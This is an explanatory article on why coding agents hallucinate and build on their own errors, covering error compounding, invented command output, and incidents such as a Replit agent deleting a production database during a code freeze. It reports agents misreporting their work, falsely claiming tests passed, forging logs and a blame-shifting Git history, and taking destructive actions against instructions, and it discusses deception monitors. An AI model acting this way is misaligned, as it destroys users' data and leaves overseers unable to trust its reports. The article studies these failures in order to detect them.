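Self-conditioning means that turns are not independent. Suppose a model's per-turn reliability is 99% until its first error and 90% afterward. The share of error-free runs is still 68%, because the lower reliability applies only after an error. The other 32% of runs would average 1.2 errors if reliability stayed at 99%, but they average 3.0 if it drops to 90%.

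The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects an error. Suppose instead that in each turn a clean run picks up a false belief with probability e, and a run with a false belief corrects it with probability r. After n turns, the share of clean runs is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

For 39 turns this gives:

| Chance of correcting the error in each turn | Clean at the end, 99% reliability | Clean at the end, 95% reliability |
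|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 14% |
| 2% | 77% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |

An agent that makes five times as many errors but corrects half of them in the next turn is more likely to end up with no uncorrected errors than one that never corrects any (91% against 68%). In a hallucination loop, the chance that the agent corrects an error is close to zero.

Earlier errors do not always make matters worse. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. A model may be able to learn from a correction in its context, just as it can copy a mistake. These percentages are per error, not per turn, so they can't go directly into the table.

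### Frozen contexts and chains of agents

The running total is a long way from an agent's real work. MIRAGE-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the snowballing study), uses situations from agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench. The researchers looked through failed runs for circumstances in which agents tend to invent things, and grouped them into six kinds:

- someone asks the agent a question outside its task
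- the environment does not change as the agent expected
- the goal is impossible
- the instructions are unclear or misleading
- the history contains repeated or failed actions
- a pop-up interrupts the work

Each test freezes the context just before the point where an agent might hallucinate, and a model generates only the next action. This makes the test repeatable, since a full run can take a different course each time. A second language model then judges whether the action is faithful to that context, using a separate prompt for each kind of risk.

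In one case, an agent has to message several people about their passwords. It tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's information to Mike. In another case, a colleague asks how long something will take, and the agent answers "1-2 weeks" without any basis.

Zhang and colleagues report that even the most advanced models they tested hallucinated in these situations, and that open models were closer to proprietary ones than expected. Models repeatedly invented buttons, assumed actions had succeeded and made up details. The benchmark shows how models act at a risky point, but measuring how much an earlier error contributed would also require testing the same context with the error removed, as in Sinha's experiment. Because each test stops after one action, the benchmark also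 can't show whether the model would have noticed its mistake in the next turn.

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent read the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and scored each answer by how poorly reference facts supported its claims. In chains of three agents, however, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

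This looks like the opposite of snowballing, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have dropped some correct claims along with the unsupported ones. Their task was also to improve an existing answer, whereas a coding agent mid-task mostly builds on what it has written.

### When a compiler or test can contradict the model

In Sinha's task, the model receives the next word whether its last total was right or wrong. A coding agent gets much more information from compilers, tests and error messages, which raises its chance of correcting an error, so the percentages from these experiments don't transfer directly to coding. A coding agent also doesn't need 39 perfect turns, since it may need only one extra command to recover from a wrong guess at a file name.

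But feedback only helps if it is relevant to the false belief. In a planning benchmark reported in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of them, the final plan contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved. The confirmation was accurate, but it didn't show whether the value was right.

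The model also has to draw the right conclusion from the feedback. In Cheng's experiment, models kept following a wrong draft even after a clear statement that it was wrong. A failing test is usually less clear, because it shows that something is wrong but not which belief to give up. In the astropy run, Gemini got a `TypeError` that contradicted the method it had invented, but it kept the method.

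### Fresh contexts, deleted attempts and summaries

If old errors mislead a model, one remedy is to remove them. In a task where the model kept a running total, Sinha and colleagues left only the most recent turns in the context, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. This works because the model needs only the last total. A coding agent may need in turn 30 what it read in turn 3, so a fixed cut-off would delete useful observations along with the errors.

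Asking the model to recheck its earlier work every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma3 at first but used up the context faster. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

Starting a new session clears the context. Nam and colleagues describe a familiar experience in which a model repeats the same failed fix until the user gives up and opens a new chat, where the model quickly finds a solution. But a coding agent's edits remain in the files. In a new session, the agent may mistake the broken code for part of the original project, so the user should first undo the changes or show the agent a `git diff`.

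A harness could also remove only the failed attempts. Cheng and colleagues had models either filter wrong drafts down to the useful steps or rewrite them before solving the problem. On the code test, filtering raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 81.0% to 87.8%, close to its normal 89.2%, but Qwen3-32B rose only from 54.9% to 62.9%, compared with 75.8% without a draft. The models had to judge for themselves which steps were wrong, and the extra passes at least doubled the compute.

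Deleting an error from the record can even do harm if the error is still present in the files or database. Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan, edited only the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few open entries ended up correct:

| What the history contained | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the mistake | 50% |
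| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| The original record and a note without useful information | 51% |
| The original record and a note naming the mistake and the right value | 66% |

A history edited to look clean was worse than an unedited one. In a second experiment with simulated everyday apps, task success was 45% after a truthful message that a change had failed, but 28% after a false message that it had succeeded.

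The note that helped had an advantage because it contained the right answer. A note that only pointed out the mistake had no clear effect. For a coding agent, this suggests that "the class is called `HTML` and inherits from `BaseReader`" is likely to help more than "`BaseWriter` does not exist". The experiment tested single edits, not complete systems for managing an agent's history.

Summaries are harder to judge because they both shorten the context and rewrite it. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the observation that the same model reasons more reliably when it has less to read, which favors summaries. But a false statement can survive in the summary. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes how false information about the game got into the goals and summaries of an agent playing Pokémon, and could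 take a very long time to undo. The report calls this "context poisoning".

A summary for a coding agent could reduce this risk by citing a source for each claim, such as the file and line or the command that returned it. In the invoice example, the claim "the project has a helper called `safe_replace`" would have no source, so the agent would have a reason to check `billing/utils.py` in the next session before importing the helper.

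## Commands that were never run: invented terminal output and test results

A quick search can correct a wrong guess about a class name, but only if the search runs. In the astropy run, Gemini wrote the search results itself, including line numbers that were off by dozens. Invented output is harder to catch than an ordinary guess because it looks like the observations that agents and users rely on to correct guesses.

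### The code that o3 could not run

The best-known case involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version and described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model had no tools in these tests and could only write text, but it often claimed to have run Python code. When users questioned this claim, the model made up more details to defend it.

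The researchers first noticed the model inventing code runs in its conversations with people. They then had another language model play the user in many more conversations and searched the transcripts for the same behavior. OpenAI's reasoning models invented code runs more often than its GPT models, such as GPT-4o.

In one conversation, the user asked for a random 512-bit prime number (about 154 digits). o3 gave a number and claimed to have generated and tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 agreed but said it had made a copying mistake, and that the real prime was lost because the program was already closed. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop.

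Transluce proposed several possible causes but couldn't check any of them directly, because OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the raw reasoning. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't do something. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may also keep describing the tool when it is missing. OpenAI's reasoning models don't see their earlier reasoning in later turns, so a model that is asked how it found a number has no record of it and may make up a method. The missing record could explain why o3 defended its claims, but not why it first made them.

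OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and made up past experiences.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes everyday chats in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users noticed such inventions and confronted the model, while others let them pass. A model can often predict what a few lines of Python will print, so even when the output is correct, the user can't tell from the reply whether the program ran.

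### How a model comes to write the result

Language models train on many tutorials, bug reports and terminal sessions, where a command is usually followed by its output. So after a model writes a command, the most likely continuation is plausible output. The model has to stop writing for the harness to run the command and return the real output.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example has repaired its import and writes all of the following in a single reply:

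| Text | Who should write it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| "I will run the date tests." | Model | Model |
| `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | Model | Model |
| `14 passed in 0.52s` | Harness | Model |
| "The bug is fixed and all tests pass." | Model, after reading the real output | Model |

If the harness treats the last line as the end of the task, `pytest` never runs.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this fault in his own harness. He tested 13 mostly older models on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The models requested a tool by writing an action as plain text, and the harness ended the run if a reply contained a line beginning "Final Answer:", even if an action came before it. The proprietary models finished 469 runs without executing a tool. In 462 of those runs, the model had written an action and a final answer in the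 same reply, so the harness skipped the action.

The table shows how often this led to an invented result. GPT-4.1-mini assigned the labels, which Gurram calls provisional until people have checked them.

| Model | Runs in which no tool ran | Of these, runs with an invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 29 |
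| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81 of 200 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 of 200 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini often failed to run a tool but usually didn't claim a result when that happened. GPT-4.1-mini rarely failed to run one, but when it did, it almost always reported a result anyway. Both rates depend on the harness as well as the model. Simulated tools don't seem to be the reason for the inventions. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

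Invented results can also pass a weak check. A scoring method that looked for words from a reference text in the answer gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%. When Gurram checked the executed calls and the reported values instead, the score fell to 5.6%. Human reviewers, who saw only a description of each task and not the true tool results, also accepted plausible answers from several runs in which no tool had run.

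### Stop sequences and structured tool calls

A stop sequence is text that makes the server end generation as soon as the model writes it. If the harness labels every real result "Observation:", a developer can make that label the stop sequence. The model writes its command, begins the label and gets cut off. The harness then runs the command and adds the real output. Gurram's harness had no stop sequence.

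A harness can get a similar effect by cutting off each reply after the first complete command. The harness in the astropy run rejected such replies instead, which left Gemini's invented output in the context.

mini-SWE-agent's 2.x releases adopted structured tool calls, a separate request format that ends the model's reply once the request is complete. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with Gurram's text format and in 93.5% with the model's own built-in function calling.

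Both methods determine when the harness takes over, but not what the model writes before or after. A model can still predict a command's output in its reasoning and treat the prediction as a result, without requesting the command. The stop sequence isn't triggered if the model introduces the invented output with other words, such as "this prints". Neither method checks the final report, where the model can still falsely claim that all tests passed.

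### Reasoning about the result instead of looking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that predict what their environment would do when they could check. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use external feedback. They ran models including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands harness and collected about 4,000 trajectories (the paper gives both 4,018 and 3,908).

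Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the patch had worked. A score of 0–3 means that the agent consistently waited for feedback, 4–7 that it sometimes relied too much on its own reasoning, and 8–10 that it relied on it completely. Three habits raise the score:

- planning at length while doing little
- sending several dependent actions at once, as if each had already succeeded
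- ending the task without checking the result

Four experts also scored 20 trajectories by hand, and the researchers report a strong correlation between their scores and Claude's.

Each additional point in the score corresponded to a rate of solved issues about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower for other models. The average score was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for the others, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's text describes the gap as nearly threefold.

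This doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. Small models, for example, had higher overthinking scores and may solve fewer issues for other reasons. A comparison within one model is more convincing. With low reasoning effort, o1 solved 21.0% of issues. When the researchers ran it twice on each issue and chose the run with the lower overthinking score, the success rate rose to 27.3%. The model's general ability can't explain that difference, though Claude's scores may also reflect other signs of a bad run.

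The name "overthinking" is slightly misleading, because long reasoning isn't the problem. o1's overthinking score was a little worse with low reasoning effort (2.77) than with high effort (2.43). With built-in function calling, the score improved to 1.05 and o1's success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole gain, because it improved o1's result on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

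The score also misses part of a hallucination loop, because it measures whether an agent waits for real output but not whether it draws the right conclusion from it. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that applies the same failing fix three times gets a perfect 0, as long as it waits for the error each time. Gemini's message with 23 commands in the astropy run would count as overthinking, but its repeated insertions of the same broken line would not.

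### False claims in OpenAI's models since o3

OpenAI tried to train this behavior out of o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle, such as missing network access. Others required a tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. Some tasks left out something essential, such as the image a question was about.

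OpenAI then compared the two models in similar situations. It counted any reply that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions as deception, even without proof of intent.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a chart with the image removed | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, although gpt-5-thinking still gave a deceptive reply in about one in six of the coding tests. The tests resemble the training tasks, so they may overstate how much the model improved in other situations. The tasks were also chosen to provoke false claims, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the model makes such claims in ordinary use.

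OpenAI had an automated monitor read the reasoning of o3 and a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking in conversations representative of real traffic. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. The deception category is broad and includes minor cases, such as leaving out sources the instructions required, so 2.1% is not the rate of invented terminal output.

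OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a later check in which GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrote the last reply in conversations typical of GPT-5.2 Thinking's users. OpenAI then automatically labelled the new replies for several kinds of deception and concluded that a very significant increase in misbehavior was unlikely. The check was mainly meant to catch models getting worse, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 makes fewer false claims than its predecessors. Because the new model writes only the last reply, the check also can't test what happens when a model builds on its own inventions over many turns.

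### Real tests and false reports in newer agents

An agent can run the tests and still give a false report. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares what four coding agents claimed to have completed with the results of hidden tests. It confirms 13 of 15 suspected cases of overstated completion. Claude Code and Codex CLI, whose tool calls a program could read, had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps.

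One of the false reports came from Codex CLI. The agent began its message by stating that both functions were implemented, but the code passed no hidden tests. Later in the same message, it disclosed that its own tests had failed because a package was missing, but a user who read only the first sentence would have missed this.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 86 cases in which a coding assistant claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having done it, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as terminal logs. In one case, an assistant caused a crash and then invented a Git commit history that shifted the blame. These counts don't show how often such failures happen, because the collection leaves out runs that went well.

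Newer models can also mix real results with inventions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but also made three unsupported claims about the experiment. In one, it wrongly described a script it hadn't checked, as confidently as it reported the measured numbers. It admitted the inventions only after the user challenged it and it read the source documents. Accurate tables are therefore weak evidence that the accompanying explanation is correct.

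The blog post *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up* (2026), by the programmer therealjhuber, is an anecdotal account of a long session in which Claude Opus 4.8 reported an attack that had never happened. The model claimed to have found hidden instructions in a file, searched for them, found nothing and retracted the claim. Within a quarter of an hour it reported the attack again and asked the user how to respond. The user chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real, and the model admitted that it wasn't. Later, in a handover document that was supposed to contain no hallucinations, it gave a long list of numbers as the output of a command that had returned an empty list. The same agent extracted the post's quotations and told part of the story, so the post isn't an independent account.

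### Confusion, training or deception

There are three common explanations for invented output, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can't tell imagined output from real output | It treats the invented output as real in its reasoning, and still makes false claims when admitting failure costs it nothing |
| Training rewarded claims of success | Of two copies of a model, the one trained to admit failure makes fewer false claims |
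| The model deceives on purpose | Its reasoning acknowledges that nothing ran, but its report claims that something did |

The explanations are compatible. The reward explanation covers how the behavior arose, while the other two describe what happens during a run. Training that rewards claimed success could produce a model that is confused about what it did or one that knowingly misreports it.

Gemini's behavior in the astropy run looks like confusion. It rejected one invented file listing in favor of another, which would make little sense if it had recognized both as its own inventions. It also relied on the invented line numbers for its next edit, and it would have had no reason to do so if it had only been trying to mislead the user.

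OpenAI's results support the reward explanation, since false claims became less frequent after training that rewarded honesty. But gpt-5-thinking differs from o3 in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one would be rewarded for admitting failure.

There is some evidence of deliberate deception too. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They write that when such requests were difficult, the model's reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception. They also suggest other explanations, and propose experiments to tell them apart.

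Because a lie depends on what the model believes, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied when pressured. A similar test for coding agents could pause a run before the final report, copy it, and ask the copy in neutral terms whether the test suite had run. If the copy says no but the original then reports passing tests, the false report is less likely to be the result of simple confusion.

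Reasoning text is useful evidence, but it may omit some of what influenced the answer. A model that could easily control its reasoning might also hide an intention to deceive. OpenAI found little sign of such control in GPT-5.4, which followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. That makes deliberate concealment less likely.

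A later confession is much weaker evidence. When a model writes "I made that up", it may be correct about the facts, especially if it has just checked the files. But the confession is new text written in response to an accusation, and it can't establish why the model made the original claim. The same is true of o3's story about the copying mistake.

### Comparing the report with the harness's log

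Users don't need to know the cause to find out whether a command ran. The harness executed the commands, so its log records which ones ran and what they returned. If an agent reports that all 14 tests pass, a user or a program can check four things:

- The log contains the test command, with output from the harness.
- The command ran after the agent's last edit.
- The output shows 14 passing tests and no failures.
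- The tests cover the behavior that the agent was supposed to fix.

If an agent reports test results but the log has no command that ran the tests, the results were invented. When the tests ran before the last edit, the output may be real, but it describes an earlier version of the code. Finally, someone has to read the tests themselves, because it's impossible to tell from a log whether they are any good.

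The comparison has to use the harness's own records, not the model's account of them. When one agent reviews another's code, therealjhuber similarly recommends keeping the reviewer's raw output and attaching each verdict to a specific version of the code. A program can then compare the reported verdict with the one the reviewer actually gave.

Simple automated checks can work badly. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that didn't appear in a tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers. In a comparison run without the monitor, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the monitor did worse than withholding answers at random. It had flagged list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported claims. A better program would compare each reported value with the output of the command that should have produced it, such as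 the number of passing tests with the last line of the `pytest` output.

Users can also do what SWE-bench does with every patch and run the tests themselves on the final files, in a clean environment.

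## Lost files and false records: what users have met

If nobody compares an agent's report with the log, a user may discover that the agent was wrong only when something goes missing. Two people described such losses within a week in July 2025. One lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The other temporarily lost a live database to the agent on Replit, a coding platform.

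### The folder that Gemini CLI took for granted

Anuraag Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) quotes him as saying he is not a developer but was experimenting with "vibe coding", or building software by telling an agent what to make. He asked Gemini CLI to rename a test folder on a Windows computer and move its files into a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`.

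WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what followed. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder and moving the files into it, then ran `mkdir` and the `move` commands. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo everything, but it found nothing to restore.

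According to Gupta, `mkdir` had failed and the agent hadn't noticed. If so, the agent ran every later command on the false assumption that `mkdir` had succeeded. A successful `mkdir` normally prints nothing, so an empty result would not have looked wrong.

### How three files become one

Gupta's explanation of the loss depends on the two uses of the Windows command `move`. If the target is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. Otherwise, it renames the file, as confirmed by tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command.

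Suppose the test folder holds three files, and an agent moves them one at a time to `..\archive`, a folder that doesn't exist. (The two dots stand for the folder one level up.) If nothing prevents overwriting, this happens:

| Command | What `..\archive` is afterwards | Contents lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | A file with the contents of `notes.txt` | None |
| `move app.py ..\archive` | A file with the contents of `app.py` | `notes.txt` |
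| `move data.csv ..\archive` | A file with the contents of `data.csv` | `notes.txt` and `app.py` |

The test folder is now empty, and the only surviving data sits in a file with no extension. Each command has reported success.

Running `dir ..\archive` after `mkdir` would have stopped this by showing the agent that nothing by that name existed. Gupta calls this a "read-after-write" check. Even after the first `move`, the check would have come in time, because no contents had been lost yet and the listing would have shown a single file where the agent expected a folder.

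Ending the target path with a backslash also helps. A Hacker News user posted a test of this in the discussion of Gupta's story (copied on the site frontpage). When the target folder was missing and its path ended in a backslash, `move` stopped with an error and moved nothing.

### What is known about Gupta's files

By default, `move` asks before it replaces a file, which the three-file example does not account for. Microsoft lists an exception for commands run from a batch script. The agent may have run its commands that way, but nobody has shown that it did. Gupta also cited Microsoft's page for what happens when the target folder is missing, but the page does not describe that case. He warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with AI's help.

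Commenters on frontpage found further problems. The agent's first `move` command was `move *`, which covers all files. One commenter wrote that this command won't run if the target doesn't exist, because it can't turn several files into one. Another wrote that it creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the output showed no such file. Some suspected the harness, because the new folder was outside the project folder and the agent had said it could work only inside the project folder.

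It isn't certain which `move` command ran. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a "purported" record of the full PowerShell session, and in PowerShell `move` is another name for a different command, `Move-Item`.

| Part of the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The agent ran `mkdir` and `move` and treated both as successful | The session record that Gupta published |
| The files were gone | Gupta's account, which the press repeated |
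| `mkdir` failed | An inference by Gupta and by the agent |
| The files overwrote one another | Gupta's AI-assisted analysis, which commenters dispute |
| The files went to "an unknown location" | The agent's own statement |

The best-supported part of the account is that the agent moved files without first checking the target directory. If `mkdir` did fail, a directory listing would have shown it, whatever happened to the files afterwards.

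*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user's bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes the same kind of overwriting on a Mac. The agent wrote a renaming loop for the shell bash, but the computer was running zsh, where the variable that should have held part of each new name was empty. The loop gave about 883 pictures the same name, overwriting all but one. Nobody seems to have confirmed the report independently. Printing the new names before renaming anything would have exposed the agent's wrong assumption about the shell.

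### Replit: a deleted database and a rollback that worked

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. On 18 July 2025, he wrote that the agent had deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that he posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

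Lemkin also said the agent generated more than 4,000 fake users, according to The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025). WinBuzzer reports that the agent made false claims about its tests.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier version of the database) was impossible and that it had destroyed all the versions. Lemkin wrote in his next post, from the same day and reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, the answer would be a hallucination if the agent had never tried the rollback or seen evidence that it was unavailable.

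An agent can disobey an instruction even when its information about the database is accurate, but news reports tend to treat all of this as one failure.

| What the agent did | How to class it |
|---|---|
| Deleted the database during a code freeze | Disobeyed instruction |
| Made changes without showing them first | Disobeyed instruction |
| Said that a rollback was impossible | Invention about Replit's own system |
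| Made false claims about its tests | Invention, if no test had returned those results |
| Generated over 4,000 fake users | Invention only if it presented them as real, since developers often use sample data |

A false belief may have led to the deletion too, but the published messages don't establish one. The clearest invention is the claim about the rollback, which could have made the damage permanent if Lemkin had believed it and stopped trying. Even after the claim had been corrected, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, then reported a few lines later that Replit had backups.

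Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. These measures limit what an agent can destroy, whether it disobeys or acts on a false premise, but they can't prevent it from telling a user that lost data can't be recovered. The platform's restore function and documentation are better sources than the agent on whether data can be recovered.

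### What an agent's apology is worth

Both agents wrote dramatic apologies. Gemini wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically" and referred to its "gross incompetence". According to Tom's Hardware, the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked it for a score. Several outlets presented these messages as confessions.

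An apology, like o3's story about the copying mistake, is new text the model writes in reply to a complaint. The context may show which commands ran, but it contains no record of a panic. People often say they panicked after a mistake like this, so a model is likely to write that too, whatever happened during the run.

A commenter in the frontpage discussion suggests testing a model by giving it a made-up history of its actions and asking why it took them. The commenter says the model will give reasons, though it never took those actions. This evidence is anecdotal, but the test is easy to repeat.

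Another commenter defends asking the agent anyway, because some harnesses hide part of the context from the user, and the agent may be able to point to a truncated output or a failed command that the user can't see. The same person describes a session where Claude was supposed to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file, `main.rs`. It then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file. That admission is reliable because the deletion appears in the transcript, but there is no comparable evidence for a statement about the agent's motives.

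Strong language is also a poor guide to how serious a failure was. One user in the discussion quotes Gemini calling itself "beyond embarrassed" and apologising for "another inexcusable error" when it was only struggling to fix some code. The tone of the message to Gupta may therefore have been the model's usual style after repeated failures.

Even the factual parts of an apology need checking. Gemini wrote that its commands had moved Gupta's files to an unknown location, but Gupta concluded that most of them no longer existed. At least one of these accounts is wrong, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to keep searching. Lemkin's agent admitted destroying the data but was wrong about whether he could recover it.

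### 20,574 sessions with real users

Incidents reach the news because they are extreme. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories to find out what usually goes wrong. They collected 14,789 sessions from public GitHub repositories where developers had used a tool called SpecStory to save their chats. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of command-line sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

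The researchers counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted such episodes with quotations. A second pass removed claims the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

GPT-5.4 also labelled the type of problem in each episode and its cause. On a sample of 100, its labels matched human experts' labels 84% of the time for type and 72% for cause. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares below can't be added up. The first, second and fourth rows are types of problem, and the third is a cause.

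| Label | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False report about its own work | 22.58% | The agent confirms that all ten parts of a task work, and the user immediately gets an error about a missing database column |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | The agent says the files named in a build error don't exist in the project, and the next build reports errors in the same files |
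| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11% | The agent writes a test that expects the year 1961 from a function that returns 1936 |
| Malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | The agent joins two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that doesn't accept it |

The most common problem, at 38.33%, was breaking an explicit instruction. It belongs with Lemkin's code freeze more than with his rollback.

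False reports account for about 3,600 episodes, or one for every six sessions on average, though some sessions contained several. Tang and colleagues write that agents consistently claimed that partial or unverified work was complete. Such reports include more than invented output, because an agent may have run real tests that missed the fault, as could have happened in the missing-column example. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of nearly half of the false reports.

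Wrong diagnoses are closer to false premises. About 41% of them happened because the agent acted too early, treating a plausible explanation as confirmed. Gemini did the same with its invented parent class in the astropy run. But an agent can also read carefully, reason poorly and reach a wrong diagnosis, so the 11.56% figure is not a hallucination rate either.

The chats are also poor evidence that a command never ran. More than a third of the episodes rejected in the second pass involved a claim that an agent had not done something, when the log might have left out its actions. Deciding such cases would require the harness's own records.

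### Who noticed, and what it cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the only visible harm was that the developer lost time and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, most often broken code. Eleven episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of the 11 involved agents acting without permission, such as by rewriting a project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work. In one, an agent's changes to a cloud login system destroyed user data, and the agent then prepared a change that would have deleted the user accounts again.

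A loss like the one Gupta reported is therefore rare in these logs, and agents seem to cause serious damage more often by disobeying instructions than by acting on a false belief. *SWE-chat* gives a similar impression. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions in that study at 50 or higher for success. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored between 2 and 15, and mostly found that the user had interrupted the agent early or the agent had done work unrelated to the request.

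Only 9.33% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' study had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The last figure does not measure how often agents catch their own errors overall, because the study includes an episode only if the developer objected, which leaves out most errors that an agent repaired before anyone complained.

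For the same reason, it leaves out every false report that the developer believed. Users tend to notice a missing feature eventually, but they may never question an invented test result if the code happens to work. The sample also consists of people who publish their chats, who may watch their agents more closely than most users do.

Agents corrected themselves more often when the environment gave them feedback. A shell rejects a command it can't parse, but no automatic check rejects a false statement in a final report. For malformed commands, the self-corrected share was 20.21%. The paper gives this as a share of all such episodes, but its totals only add up if it is a share of the resolved ones.

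From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but false reports made up a growing share of those problems. Part of that growth may come from the increasing use of command-line sessions, where false reports were more common (26.66% of episodes) than in code editors (20.36%). Within each type of session, the share still rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

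## 1,184 failed terminal runs: when the false belief enters and when the faking starts

The chat logs in Tang and colleagues' study show when a developer objected, which may be long after the agent went wrong. Finding the turn where it went wrong means reading the whole trajectory. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure as a Process* for 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs, 1,184 of which failed. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by turn 7. In about a quarter of the failed runs, the agent faked success, and most of the faking began only when the run was already lost.

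### Which runs the study covers

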